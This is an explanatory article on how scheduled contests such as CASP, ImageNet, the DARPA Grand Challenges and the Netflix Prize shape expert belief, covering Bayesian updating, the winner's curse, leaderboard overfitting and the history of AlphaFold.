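# Scheduled scientific contests and expert belief: CASP, the DARPA Grand Challenges, ImageNet and the Netflix Prize

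## What scheduled contests are and how a change in expert belief can be observed

A scheduled contest is a public test of competing methods on the same task, with the dates and scoring rules announced in advance. Every two years since 1994, researchers have sent predictions of protein shapes to CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, before anyone has published the measured shapes. From 2010 to 2017, computer vision researchers competed each year in the ImageNet challenge to name the objects in photographs. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) held three races for driverless vehicles between 2004 and 2007. From 2006 to 2009, the film rental company Netflix offered a million dollars for better predictions of its customers' film ratings.

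All four contests have a reputation as turning points, when experts changed their minds about what was possible. That reputation is hard to check because a contest can be related to a change in belief in three ways. It can cause the change, when experts see a result they did not expect and revise their beliefs. It can merely put a date on a change that was already under way. Or it can publicise a belief that specialists have held for some time, so that funders, journalists and people in neighbouring fields learn of it.

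The Netflix Prize shows how easily these are confused. Matrix factorization describes each viewer and each film by a short list of numbers, and predicts a rating from how well the two lists match. *Datasets*, a chapter of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, traces the technique to a 1998 paper on film recommendation and to work on search from 1990, though many people credit the contest with discovering that it works for recommending films. Before the contest, researchers had not known that it beat the rival methods, which predict a rating from the ratings of similar viewers or films. The chapter gives the clear leaderboard and the credible data some of the credit for settling the question. So the contest did not produce the technique, but it made the technique famous and may well have caused the belief that it was the best one available.

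### The parts of a scheduled contest

Researchers who test their own methods also choose the data and the measure, and their results tend to make the methods look better than they are, even when nobody intends it. Stolovitzky, Saez-Rodriguez and colleagues (2023), in *AI Competitions and Benchmarks*, call this the "self-assessment trap". In an early case, around 1960, Bill Highleyman and a colleague at Bell Labs, the American telephone laboratory, put handwritten letters and digits onto punch cards so that different groups could test their character-reading methods on the same data. Bledsoe and Browning had reported 78.4% accuracy for their method, but it reached only 19.6% on Highleyman's characters (Orr and Kang, 2024, *AI as a Sport*). Harder characters may explain some of the gap, but nobody could have found it without shared data.

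The remedy is called the common task framework. Every group gets the same data, the same task and the same score, and a neutral party holds a hidden test set of examples used only for scoring, whose answers the contestants never see. DARPA adopted the framework in the 1980s for speech recognition and other tasks, after AI researchers had promised funders much more than they delivered. Some fields still don't use it. *Common Task Framework For a Critical Evaluation of Scientific Machine Learning Algorithms* (2025) finds weak baselines, reporting bias and inconsistent evaluation in machine learning for the natural sciences.

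A scheduled contest applies this framework on a fixed date. It has a shared task, a blind test (the contestants do not know the answers when they submit), a common score, an independent assessor and a public ranking. CASP is a clear example. Experimentalists tell the organisers which structures they are about to solve. In the 2026 round, the organisers released the matching sequences, which give the order of each molecule's chemical units, from late April to the end of July, and the prediction season was over by 11 September. Assessors then compared the predictions with the measured structures. They also score blind, according to *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment*, and the rules of CASP (2026) bar them from competing in the part they judge. The results were due on 29 November, the day before the conference opened.

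The blind test carries most of the weight, for a statistical reason. A score is usually an average over n test examples:

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here f is the method, xᵢ is what the contestant sees, yᵢ is the true answer, and ℓ is the penalty for the gap between prediction and answer. Experts want to know R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], the average penalty on cases nobody has looked at yet. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) gives three conditions that together let one read R̂ as an estimate of R: the test examples are independent of the method, they are independent draws from a single distribution, and there are enough of them. Hiding the answers protects only the first condition, and the contests differ on the other two. ImageNet had roughly 100 test images for each of 1,000 categories. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*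 (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2025) counts 101 CASP targets in 2024. Those targets were whatever experimentalists happened to be working on, so they were not a random sample of any population.

Scheduled contests are easy to confuse with one-off prizes and standing benchmarks. A one-off prize pays whoever first reaches a fixed goal. For example, the British Longitude Prize of 1714 was offered for a way of finding a ship's longitude at sea, a problem the clockmaker John Harrison solved with the marine chronometer. Such a prize produces one result, at an unpredictable time, and leaves no regular record of how close everyone else had come. A standing benchmark is a dataset on which anyone can score a method at any time. MNIST, a collection of 70,000 images of handwritten digits, has served as one since 1998, and current methods read about 99.87% of its test digits correctly. Because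 its answers are public, a group can try a hundred versions of a method and publish the best.

These categories overlap. The Netflix Prize was partly a one-off prize, because it had a fixed goal, and partly a benchmark, because its leaderboard ran continuously for nearly three years. Only its yearly progress prizes followed a schedule. ImageNet changed completely from a scheduled contest into a benchmark. ImageNet's *Beyond ILSVRC* (2017) announced the workshop that closed the competition, and nine days after the final results ImageNet (2017) handed the tasks to Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning competitions.

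### Four unlike contests

| | CASP | ImageNet challenge | DARPA Grand Challenges | Netflix Prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years | 1994 to present | 2010 to 2017 | 2004, 2005, 2007 | October 2006 to September 2009 |
| Rounds | 17 by the end of 2026 | 8 | 3 | 1, with yearly progress prizes |
| Task | Predict the three-dimensional structure of proteins and, later, of other molecules | Say which of 1,000 kinds of object a photograph shows; later also locate objects | Drive a course with no human at the wheel: desert twice, then a mock town with traffic | Predict how many stars (1 to 5) a customer gave a film |
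| Main score | GDT_TS, from 0 to 100: how closely a predicted protein structure matches the measured one | Top-5 error: share of images whose correct label is not among five guesses | Time to finish the course; in 2007 also obedience to traffic rules | RMSE (root mean squared error): typical gap between predicted and actual rating, with large gaps weighted more |
| Prize | Invitation to speak at the conference | Invitation to present at the workshop | $1 million in 2004; $2 million in 2005; $3.5 million over three places in 2007 | $1 million for a 10% improvement; $50,000 progress prizes |
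| Who held the answers | Experimentalists and organisers, before publication | The organisers, behind an evaluation server | No answer key; DARPA gave out the exact route or missions only shortly before the start | Netflix, which kept about 3 million ratings secret |

A CASP win is worth more than the prize row suggests. A team from Nankai University and the supercomputing centre in Tianjin took several first places in the 2026 round. Mao and Yang (2026), in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, reported this for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua as a win at the "Olympics" of the field. ImageNet likewise offered the "most successful and innovative" entries a place on the programme of a leading conference.

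How much of the test stayed the same matters more for judging beliefs. CASP needs unpublished structures, so it uses new targets every round. This keeps the test fresh but makes rounds hard to compare. Scores for protein complexes rose a little from 2022 to 2024, but Kryshtafovych and colleagues warn that easier targets may account for some of the gain. ImageNet's organisers replaced 321 of the 1,000 categories in 2011 and another 90 in 2012, then left the classification data unchanged, according to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014). Error rates from those later years compare well with one another, but reusing the data risks adaptive overfitting, in which repeated tuning against one test set yields gains that vanish on fresh data. Netflix ran the same risk with its single dataset of about 100 million ratings. DARPA changed the course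 for each of its three races and the task itself for the last one, so the results don't form a trend.

### Four signs of a changed consensus

Expert consensus is what most active researchers in a field believe is true or feasible, and an update is a change in that belief after new evidence. Nobody can observe either directly, but four kinds of indirect evidence are available: dated forecasts, declarations that a problem is solved or feasible, adoption of the winning method, and movement of money and people.

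Dated forecasts are the clearest evidence, because forecasters cannot change them once the result is known. If the same people forecast again after the contest, the difference between their two answers is the change in belief. But researchers seldom publish probabilities about next year's contest, and those who do may not be typical of their field. Wording also matters, because forecasters asked when computers will predict protein structures "accurately" must each decide what that means.

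Declarations are much easier to find. Kryshtafovych and colleagues wrote in 2025 that AlphaFold2, a deep learning program from Google DeepMind, had "largely solved" the structures of single proteins at the 2020 round. They added that assessors once asked whether the methods were useful at all, and now mostly ask how close the field is to not needing experiments. Such a statement is good evidence of what they believed in 2025, but weaker evidence of what they believed in 2019, and weaker still of what anyone else believed. Two of them also founded CASP, which gives them some reason to think it mattered.

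Memory can distort a change in belief in either direction. People who know an outcome tend to recall having expected it (hindsight bias), which makes an update look smaller than it was. People describing a revolution may instead exaggerate the earlier scepticism. Russakovsky and colleagues call the 2012 ImageNet result the "major breakthrough", but they organised the contest and were writing two years later. A referee's report or a grant decision from the autumn of 2012 would be stronger evidence. Declarations can also be wrong. According to CASP, some people claimed that deep learning had solved the structures of nucleic acids (RNA and DNA), but in the 2024 round and a later Kaggle contest, deep-learning methods usually did no better than older ones.

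Adoption is useful evidence of expert belief because people have to spend their own working time on it. By 2014, two years after a convolutional network (a kind of neural network suited to images) first won at ImageNet, all the top contestants relied heavily on such networks. In CASP's 2024 round, the large majority of methods incorporated some version of AlphaFold. But contestants have reason to copy a winner whatever they think about the future of the field, and anyone could use AlphaFold through a public server. Failure to adopt a method is ambiguous too. Orr and Kang note that Netflix never put the winning entry into service because a blend of 104 algorithms required too much engineering for the extra accuracy. Netflix's engineers may still have learned a lot about prediction.

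*Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge (ILSVRC) 2017* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2017) gives the number of entries to ImageNet each year: 35 in 2010, 15 in 2011, 29 in 2012, 81 in 2013, 123 in 2014, 157 in 2015, 172 in 2016 and 115 in 2017, the final year. The rise after 2012 is consistent with that year's result drawing researchers in, but there are other possible explanations. Graphics processors had made large networks practical, and the organisers added object detection in 2013 and video in 2015. These changes could have raised the count by themselves. Funding is a slower indicator than entries, because a grant or a new laboratory may follow a change of belief by a year or more, and funders copy one another.

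No single sign shows whether a contest caused a change in expert belief, recorded it or only publicised it, but the order in which the signs appear can help. If the contest caused the change, forecasts from the months before it should look pessimistic, and specialists should switch methods soon after. If the change was already under way, some of the switching and optimism should predate the result. If the contest only publicised the change, outsiders' views should shift while specialists' views hardly change.

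### Distortions

A contest can mislead experts by changing their beliefs too little or too much. CASP's scores for single proteins hardly rose between 2022 and 2024. Kryshtafovych and colleagues attribute this to a ceiling, since predictions for most proteins already match measurements about as closely as measurement error allows. Someone who saw only the scores might conclude instead that the methods had stalled. This problem is called saturation, when the best systems score so high that a test no longer separates them. Contests with many entrants can have the opposite effect and lead experts to read too much into a good score. When hundreds of teams enter, some will score well by luck, and Stolovitzky and colleagues point out that this lowers the statistical significance of any one solution.

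Updating a belief about the wrong thing is probably more common. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe a series of inferences from a score, each of which needs further conditions: to unseen examples of the same kind, to other benchmarks, to the task in general, to the best that any method could do, and finally to a practical decision. They find that the ranking of methods on ImageNet carries over to other image tests far better than the error rates do. In 2012, the conclusion that convolutional networks were the better method was therefore better supported than the conclusion that computers could now recognise 84% of objects. The scoring rule is another reason for care, because a system that guesses "miniature schnauzer", "tiger", "pirate", "shovel" and "fan" gets full marks for a picture of a miniature schnauzer.

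Poor results are just as easy to misread. Entrants in the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017 submitted 160 models to predict how the lives of American teenagers had turned out by age 15. The best score on any outcome was 0.23, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average. This doesn't show that lives are unpredictable unless one can rule out that the survey was too small or missed important factors.

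Contests can also narrow research, because people work on what earns points. CASP's organisers use this effect deliberately. They chose the categories for 2026 to draw effort towards problems on which deep learning still fails. In the Netflix Prize, thousands of teams kept reducing the error in predicted star ratings until 2009, even though the ratings mattered less to Netflix after it began streaming films in 2007 and could soon see what customers watched, paused and abandoned.

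Gaming means raising a score without any improvement that would matter outside the contest, most often by tuning to the leaderboard. Netflix guarded against this by using half of its secret ratings for the public leaderboard and the other half to decide the winner.

The last distortion is delay, which comes from the contest calendar. A group that finished a new method in October 2024, just after the prediction season of CASP's sixteenth round, had to wait until late April 2026 for new targets and until the end of that November for the results. Kryshtafovych and colleagues write that everyone will "have to wait until the next CASP to find out" whether better methods will overcome the remaining barriers to experimental accuracy.

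## What theory predicts a blind, dated test does to belief

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change that a piece of evidence should make to a belief. In its simplest form, one multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio:

odds after = odds before × P(evidence if the claim is true) / P(evidence if the claim is false)

Suppose an expert gives a new method a 10% chance of working, or odds of 1 to 9, and its inventors then report a success on their own data. Inventors can choose a flattering dataset, so suppose they report such a success for 90% of working methods and 45% of useless ones. The report is then twice as likely if the method works, so the odds become 2 to 9 and the expert's belief should rise to about 18%. Suppose instead that the method wins a blind test, which 60% of working methods and 3% of useless ones would win. A win is 20 times as likely if the method works, so the odds become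 20 to 9 and belief should rise to about 69%. If the method loses, belief should fall to about 4%.

Most of the difference between 2 and 20 comes from how often a useless method would produce the same result. Hidden answers make this rarer because contestants cannot fit their methods to them. Rivals who try equally hard also make it rarer, because inventors who run the comparison themselves tend to tune their own method more carefully than the competing one. A public ranking helps too, because contestants cannot choose which of their results to report.

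Publishing only some results can make readers more confident of a false claim. *Publication bias and the canonization of false facts* (Nissen, Magidson and colleagues, 2016) models a community that tests one claim repeatedly and updates after each published result. In one example, a test supports a true claim 60% of the time and a false claim 20% of the time, so a positive result is three times as likely if the claim is true. Researchers publish every positive result but only a tenth of the negative ones. Positive results then make up 94% of the literature on a true claim and 71% of the literature on a false one, a ratio of only about 1.3. Readers who don't know about the missing results still multiply their odds by 3 after each positive result, so on average each new paper makes them more confident of a false claim. If researchers had published everything, the same experiments would have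 made readers less confident. A tenth is realistic. Nissen and colleagues cite a review of antidepressant trials registered with the US drug regulator, in which companies and researchers had published 37 of 38 positive trials as positive, but only 3 of 24 negative trials as negative.

A win is still limited as evidence, because one method would rank first even if every method entered were useless. First place therefore supports the belief that a method beats the others entered. Belief that the problem is solvable needs support from the score itself, or from a fixed standard such as reaching the end of a course.

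### Why it matters that everyone sees the ranking

Bayes' rule describes one expert at a time, but whether a whole field changes course also depends on what its members believe about one another. A researcher who takes up a new method needs reviewers who will accept it, students who want to learn it and colleagues who will write software for it. If most people in a field have privately concluded that the new method is better, but each thinks the others are still sceptical, each has a good reason to stay with the old one.

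A public ranking can break this deadlock. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) distinguishes mutual knowledge, where everyone knows something, from common knowledge, where everyone also knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. In one of its examples, two diners at a picnic both have barbecue sauce on their faces, and each can see only the other's face. The cook announces that at least one face is messy, and rings a bell repeatedly until the messy diners have wiped theirs. At the first ring nobody moves, because each diner sees a messy face that might be the only one. A diner who saw a clean face would have wiped their own at once, so each infers from the other's hesitation that their own face is messy, and both wipe at the second ring. Both already knew that at least one face was messy, but without the announcement neither could have worked out that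 their own was.

People seem to treat public events in this way. De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026), in *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, showed participants videos in which two security guards saw a coffee spill, either in full view of each other or each from behind a bookshelf. They then asked whether a chain of "he knows that she knows" held 18 layers deep. 89.5% of participants agreed that it did when the guards were in full view, compared with 17.5% when they were hidden. The paper also describes earlier experiments in which people could take a risk that paid off only if a partner took it too. They were more willing to take it when the news reached them by a public signal than when it came through private messages.

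Experts who hear the results together in a conference hall know that their colleagues have heard them too. A contest can therefore lead a field to adopt a method when private evidence had not, even if few experts change their private opinion of it. This makes a sudden wave of adoption harder to interpret, because researchers may have revised their beliefs about the method or only their beliefs about their colleagues. Private forecasts would help distinguish these explanations, because a forecaster gains nothing by matching colleagues' predictions.

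*Who's afraid of common knowledge?* argues that claims about the importance of common knowledge may confuse merely public information with common knowledge in the technical sense, which requires that everyone knows a fact, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Public information is probably enough for contests. A researcher choosing a method needs to be fairly sure that reviewers have seen the ranking, but further layers of knowledge make no practical difference. A more serious limit is that a ranking makes scores public but leaves each expert's conclusions private. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two people with the same starting beliefs must hold equal probabilities for an event if those probabilities are common knowledge. Experts at a contest usually meet neither condition, so they can see the same results and still disagree.

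### Expected results and small gaps

An expert who already gave the method a 90% chance of working should move only to 99.4% after the same blind win, a rise of 9 percentage points compared with the sceptic's 59. A decisive result can therefore hardly change opinion in a field because most of its members were already convinced. A result that both sides of a dispute predicted should not change belief either. If scores have risen by two points in every round, another two-point rise is about as likely on either view, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

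Other results should leave belief alone because the gap between the methods is noise. If a method has error rate p on n independent test examples, the standard error, which is the typical distance between the measured rate and the true one, is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

The winning entry at ImageNet in 2012 had a top-5 error of 15.3% on 100,000 test images, which gives a standard error of about 0.11 percentage points. It beat the next team by about ten points, too much to be explained by chance in the choice of test images. A round of CASP has about 90 targets. The same error rate measured on 90 examples would have a standard error of 3.8 points, 33 times as large. CASP's scores are not error rates, but halving the noise in their averages also takes four times as many targets.

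Small contests can recover some precision by comparing methods example by example. If a hard target lowers everyone's score, the difference between two scores varies less than either score does. But many gaps at the top of a ranking are still too small to distinguish from chance. In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) ran such paired tests on submissions to a Kaggle photo-rating contest with 200 teams. They compared the top submission on the public leaderboard with each of the next nine, using 8,400 separate test examples. After correcting for the number of comparisons, they found that the top submission differed significantly only from those in eighth and ninth place.

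### The winner's curse

The standard error applies to a method chosen in advance, but experts usually pay attention to the winner, which came first partly through luck. Suppose 100 teams have equally good methods and the noise in their scores is independent. The best of 100 random draws from a normal distribution lies on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's score should be about 2.5 standard errors better than its true level. With ten teams, the gap would be about 1.5 standard errors. On ImageNet's 100,000 images, 2.5 standard errors come to only 0.3 percentage points. With 90 test examples they come to 9.5 points, and a method with a true error of 15.3% could win with a measured error of roughly 6%.

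Real contests inflate the winner's score less than this, for two reasons. First, a method that is far better than the rest doesn't need luck to win, so its score is hardly inflated. Second, competing methods tend to fail on the same examples, which moves all their scores up or down together. If the correlation between any two teams' noise is 0.75, the inflation falls from 2.5 standard deviations to about 1.25.

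In *SOTA or Luck?* (2026), Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues estimated the winner's curse on real leaderboards by resampling. They drew a random subset of the test tasks, ranked the models again, and measured how far the new winner's score on the subset exceeded its score on all the tasks. They repeated this 5,000 times, averaged the excess, and scaled it down to account for the full test's larger size. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software engineering tasks, two of 173 models tied for first place with 79.2%, and the estimated inflation was 0.9 percentage points. The calculation for equal teams with independent noise would have given nearly five points. Even 0.9 points was enough to matter, because seven of the 13 increases in that leaderboard's top score in 2025 were smaller.

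This bias remains even when the test is kept private, because the luck lies in which tasks the test happens to contain. Testing the winner again on fresh examples removes it. CASP does this when a winning group returns for the next round, but experts must wait until then for the correction. Anyone choosing the interval between rounds has to weigh that delay.

### How repeated submissions wear out a hidden test set

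The argument so far assumes that each team submits once. If 1,000 methods are fixed in advance and tested on 4,000 hidden examples, one can be 95% sure that every measured error rate is within 3.6 percentage points of its true value, compared with 2.1 points for a single method. Testing many methods widens the margin only slightly because it grows with the square root of the logarithm of their number.

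This guarantee fails once contestants see a score and use it to design their next submission. Blum and Hardt demonstrate this with an attack that needs no knowledge of the subject. On a test of 4,000 yes-or-no questions, the attacker submits 500 sheets of random answers, keeps those that score better than 50%, and combines them by majority vote on each question. Each kept sheet is right slightly more often than chance, by luck, and the vote adds these small advantages together. The combined sheet should get about 58% of the 4,000 questions right, but 50% of any others. The false gain grows with √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n the number of hidden answers. In a simulation of the attack, Blum and Hardt found that rounding the scores to five decimal places, as Kaggle did, gave no protection.

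The textbook remedy is to keep the test set in a "vault" until the end of the research. In practice researchers evaluate methods on popular test sets tens of thousands of times, according to Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2021), in *Fairness and Machine Learning*. Blum and Hardt's alternative, the Ladder, lets contestants go on submitting but limits what they learn. The organiser chooses a threshold η and starts with a best error L₀ of infinity. For each submission fₜ, the organiser then does the following:

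1. Compute R̂(fₜ), the error on the hidden test set.
2. If R̂(fₜ) < Lₜ₋₁ − η, set Lₜ to R̂(fₜ), rounded to the nearest multiple of η. Otherwise set Lₜ = Lₜ₋₁.
3. Show the contestant Lₜ.

If η is 1 percentage point and a contestant's best error so far is 30%, a submission with 29.5% error leaves the reported score at 30%. A submission with 28.4% error changes it to 28%. The attack on the yes-or-no test now fails because nearly all the random sheets produce the same reply.

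Error can fall from 100% to 0 in only about 1/η steps of size η, so the organiser reveals something new only about that many times, however many submissions arrive. This limits the number of different histories a contestant could see, and therefore the number of methods they could be led to submit. Blum and Hardt can then treat all these methods in their proof as if they had been fixed in advance. With a suitable η, the displayed best error differs from the true one by at most a constant times (log(kn)/n)^(1/3). They also prove that no rule can do better than about (log k/n)^(1/2). Hardt's *Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017) came closer to this limit with a randomised version whose error shrinks as 1/n^0.4. Ignoring constants and logarithms, with a million hidden examples the displayed error could be off by 1 percentage point under the original rule and 0.4 points under the randomised one, against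 a theoretical limit of 0.1 points.

The guarantee covers only the best result so far, and real improvements smaller than the threshold go unreported. The guarantee also assumes that contestants don't open extra accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of hidden examples needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts, so if a contestant uses ten accounts instead of one, the organiser needs about ten times as many examples.

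Choosing η in advance is awkward, so Blum and Hardt also give a version that sets the threshold from the data, at roughly the size of the noise in the difference between two submissions. They replayed 1,785 submissions to the photo-rating contest under this version and got almost the same ranking as Kaggle had. That contest had little overfitting even without the Ladder. This seems to be common, since *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* found little overfitting in more than a hundred Kaggle contests. Barocas and colleagues suggest that researchers follow something like the Ladder without meaning to, because they publish a method only when it clearly beats the previous best.

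### When an expert may ignore a large win

A contest can avoid all these statistical problems and still have little effect on an expert who thinks it set the wrong task. A score supports a wider conclusion only if further conditions hold, so an expert who denies that they hold can accept the score and reject the conclusion. Freiesleben and Zezulka give the example of GraphCast, a neural network that beat a leading operational weather forecasting system on several standard measures. At longer ranges it tends to produce blurred forecasts, and the standard measures often penalise missed storms too lightly. Someone who needs storm warnings could accept all those scores and still not want to use it.

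The same arithmetic as before shows how much such doubts should count. Let a be the probability that the contest task represents the goal. If it does, the blind win takes the expert from 10% to 69%. If it doesn't, the expert stays at 10%. Provided the win was equally likely in both cases, the new belief is

a × 69% + (1 − a) × 10%

An expert who puts *a*, the probability that the task is a good one, at 20% should move to about 22%, and one who puts it at 5% should move only to 13%. A bigger win would add little, since even proof that the method was the best possible at its task would bring the first expert only to 28%. More rounds of the same task can't take that expert any higher unless they also persuade the expert that the task was a good one.

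Doubts about whether a test represents the wider problem are sometimes right. In the 1990s support vector machines did about as well as neural networks at reading handwritten digits. Barocas and colleagues give this as one reason interest in neural networks dwindled, years before the networks proved clearly superior on ImageNet. A researcher who had doubted that digits represented vision in general would have been slower to give up on neural networks.

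But doubt about the task is also a convenient excuse for anyone whose favoured method has lost. The announced date helps because experts can read the rules and say how far they trust the task before anyone knows the result. Someone who put a at 50% beforehand should end up at about 40% after the win. If they stay near 10% and explain that the task was never a fair test, they have changed their mind about the contest instead of the method, and they need a reason other than the result.

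## CASP: blind tests of protein structure prediction since 1994

A protein is a chain of amino acids, typically a few hundred, that folds into a particular three-dimensional shape. Biologists want to know the shape because it largely determines what the protein can bind to and do. Laboratories can read the order of the amino acids cheaply, but measuring the shape can take months or years. Structure prediction means computing the shape from the order of the amino acids.

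By the early 1990s many groups had announced methods for predicting protein structure, but the biologists who were supposed to use them had come to distrust the announcements, with good reason. Proteins with a common ancestor tend to keep similar shapes long after their sequences have diverged. A group could in good faith set aside a random tenth of the known proteins for testing and still leave close relatives of many of them in the other nine tenths, which could make its method look more accurate than it was. John Moult and Krzysztof Fidelis founded CASP to avoid this problem by testing methods on structures that had not yet been published, so nobody could have tuned a method to them.

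### One round, from secret structure to conference talk

The contest depends on experimentalists who are willing to delay releasing their results. PDBj, the Japanese arm of the public archive of measured structures, set out the terms for 2026. Experimentalists had to keep their data out of papers, preprints, database releases and conference talks until the predictions were in, and had to give the organisers the measured coordinates by 1 September. In return, they could co-author papers in the journal issue on the round. In 2024, according to Kryshtafovych and colleagues, 56 experimental groups in 15 countries supplied targets. The groups had measured about half of the structures with X-rays and nearly all the rest with electron microscopes.

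Two kinds of entrant predict structures from the sequences the organisers publish. Servers are programs that must answer automatically, typically within three days. Expert groups get longer and may use their own judgement. Part-way through the 2026 season, registered entrants included 195 expert groups and 74 servers (CASP, 2026). An entrant may submit several predictions for a target but marks one as its first choice, so the assessors can check whether it picked its best. For much of CASP's history the expert groups did better than the servers. In 2024 a server had the best scores for single proteins, which suggests that human judgement no longer adds much to those predictions.

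Assessors often rank the groups by z-scores. A z-score is the number of standard deviations by which a prediction beats the average prediction for the same target, so a group gains most by doing well on targets that other groups predict badly. These rankings only compare groups with one another, so judging how good the predictions are requires a score that compares them with the measured structure.

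The organisers also require every group to describe its method in an abstract. Groups that don't send one get no talk at the conference and no recognition from the assessors.

### The GDT_TS score

CASP's main accuracy score is an average of four percentages:

GDT_TS = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

A program first lays the predicted structure over the measured one as closely as it can. P₁ is then the percentage of the chain's amino acids predicted within 1 ångström (Å) of their measured positions, and P₂, P₄ and P₈ are the percentages within 2, 4 and 8 Å. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and neighbouring amino acids in a chain sit about 3.8 Å apart. A prediction with 50% of the chain within 1 Å, 75% within 2 Å, 90% within 4 Å and 95% within 8 Å scores 77.5.

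Mohammed AlQuraishi, a computational biologist who competed in the 2018 round, gives a rough guide to the scale in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* (2020). Random predictions score about 20, predictions with roughly the right overall shape about 50, and those with an accurate overall shape about 70. Scores exceed 90 only when the small details are also right, and he considers anything above 95 to be within experimental accuracy.

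A stricter version of the score, GDT_HA, halves each of the four distances. If the prediction in the example has 20% of its chain within 0.5 Å, its GDT_HA is about 59. Both scores average over the whole chain, so a high score can mislead a user. A drug designer may care about ten amino acids around the pocket where a drug would bind, but a prediction for a chain of 300 could misplace all ten and still score above 90.

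### From a flat decade to the first AlphaFold

For roughly ten years before the 2012 round, the best scores barely rose on the hardest targets, the "free modelling" proteins whose overall fold resembles no known structure. These results were still useful, because anyone who announced a breakthrough during those years had to explain why the public record showed so little progress.

The stagnation ended when researchers learned to use evolutionary data to infer which amino acids touch in a folded protein. If one of two touching amino acids mutates, the contact may break, and a matching mutation in the other can restore it. Positions that touch therefore tend to change together across thousands of related proteins. Researchers extracted these pairs from the sequences of a protein's relatives and used them as a list of contacts that the folded chain must satisfy. AlQuraishi's *AlphaFold @ CASP13*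 (2018) reports that scores barely moved in the 2014 round, because most of the hard targets had too few known relatives, but rose substantially in 2016.

By then Jinbo Xu's group had also used deep learning, training a convolutional network to clean up the noisy list of contacts. People often call the 2020 result the field's "ImageNet moment", after the image recognition contest, but AlQuraishi thinks Xu's 2016 paper comes closest to deserving the name because it first showed that deep learning made a real difference to predicting protein structures. If he is right, the shift to deep learning began with a paper, and CASP confirmed it.

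DeepMind (now Google DeepMind) first entered CASP in 2018. Its program AlphaFold came first on the hard targets, and AlQuraishi estimated its improvement at about 1.8 times the recent average per round. The runner-up, from Yang Zhang's group, improved by almost exactly the average amount, so a little over half of AlphaFold's gain was progress the field was making anyway.

Specialists had also anticipated some of the rest. A few weeks before the results, Xu posted a preprint describing a program that predicted the distances between amino acids, rather than just whether each pair was in contact, and some participants expected this approach to win. AlphaFold also predicted distances, but it kept the probability of every distance for each pair, while Xu's program kept only the likeliest one. AlphaFold turned these probabilities into a smooth function that gave likelier shapes lower scores, then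 adjusted the chain step by step until the score stopped falling. Halfway through the prediction season, DeepMind's team discovered that this simple procedure was enough and dropped the more complicated one it had been using.

The 2018 result still shook academics. AlQuraishi reports that they first feared DeepMind had outsmarted them with a brilliant insight, then felt relieved that its ideas were close to their own, and then began to play the result down as a product of Google's money. According to CASP, that round was the first in which methods got the folds of most proteins right. AlQuraishi's estimate was similar but more guarded. He thought that methods predicted the overall fold very well in perhaps 30% of cases and reasonably well in another 20%.

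### AlQuraishi's forecasts and the 2020 result

Within days of the 2018 conference, AlQuraishi published a forecast. He wrote that if the trend continued, mean GDT_TS might reach about 85 in two more rounds, and the problem of predicting a protein's overall shape could then be called solved. He saw no real reason to expect the trend to continue without new ideas. He also suspected that people had left the conference too optimistic, because DeepMind's entry into the field was a one-time event.

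Two years later AlphaFold2 scored a median of 92.4. AlQuraishi then published what else he had expected in 2018, along with a new forecast.

| When he held the view | When he published it | What he expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2018 | December 2018 | Mean GDT_TS of about 85 on hard targets by 2022, if the trend continued | Median of 92.4 on all targets in 2020 |
| 2018 | December 2020 | Typical error of 4 Å by 2022 | 1.6 Å in 2020 |
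| 2018 | December 2020 | GDT_TS above 90 for most targets in the late 2020s | Reached in 2020 |
| Shortly before the 2020 conference, on hearing that DeepMind would declare the problem solved | December 2020 | Median GDT_TS of about 80 | 92.4 |
| December 2020 | December 2020 | Going from single proteins to complexes of several will be easier than solving single proteins was | Very large gain in 2022, little further gain in 2024 |

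The miss was somewhat smaller than the first row suggests. The 85 was a mean for the hardest targets, while the 92.4 is a median for all targets, and a few bad predictions lower a mean much more than a median. The miss in timing is clearer, since the overall shapes came two years earlier than expected and the fine detail most of a decade earlier.

He published the two expectations from 2018 only in 2020, so he may have misremembered them. Hindsight bias would have led him to recall expecting the result, but he recalled not expecting it. Some readers had quoted his 2018 post as a successful prediction, and he insisted that it was not one. He might also have exaggerated his earlier doubts, but his later account fits what he wrote in 2018. He said then that the field was much further from a solution on the stricter GDT_HA score, and that it was unclear whether anyone had made detectable progress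 towards the accuracy that drug design needs.

His forecast of ordinary academic progress was quite good, but he didn't foresee what DeepMind would do. In 2020 he observed that the second-best group was roughly on track for the field to reach a typical error of 4 Å by 2022. Forecasts that extend a trend often miss what one unusual team will do, and a contest result can't correct that in advance.

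One forecaster is a small sample, but the organisers also left evidence of what they believed. Their grant from the US National Institutes of Health is recorded in *Center for Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP)* (2024). In the abstract, they wrote that predictions were "still seldom competitive with experiment" and proposed to nurture methods for refining rough first predictions. The abstract mentions the proteins of the virus that causes COVID-19, so they must have written it in 2020 or later, and probably before they saw AlphaFold2's results. After those results, they dropped the refinement category from the 2022 round, along with the category for predicting contacts, the technique that had driven the gains of the previous decade. Their decision to abandon part of their own funded plan is better evidence that their beliefs changed than any statement would be.

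### Who believed the result, and how quickly

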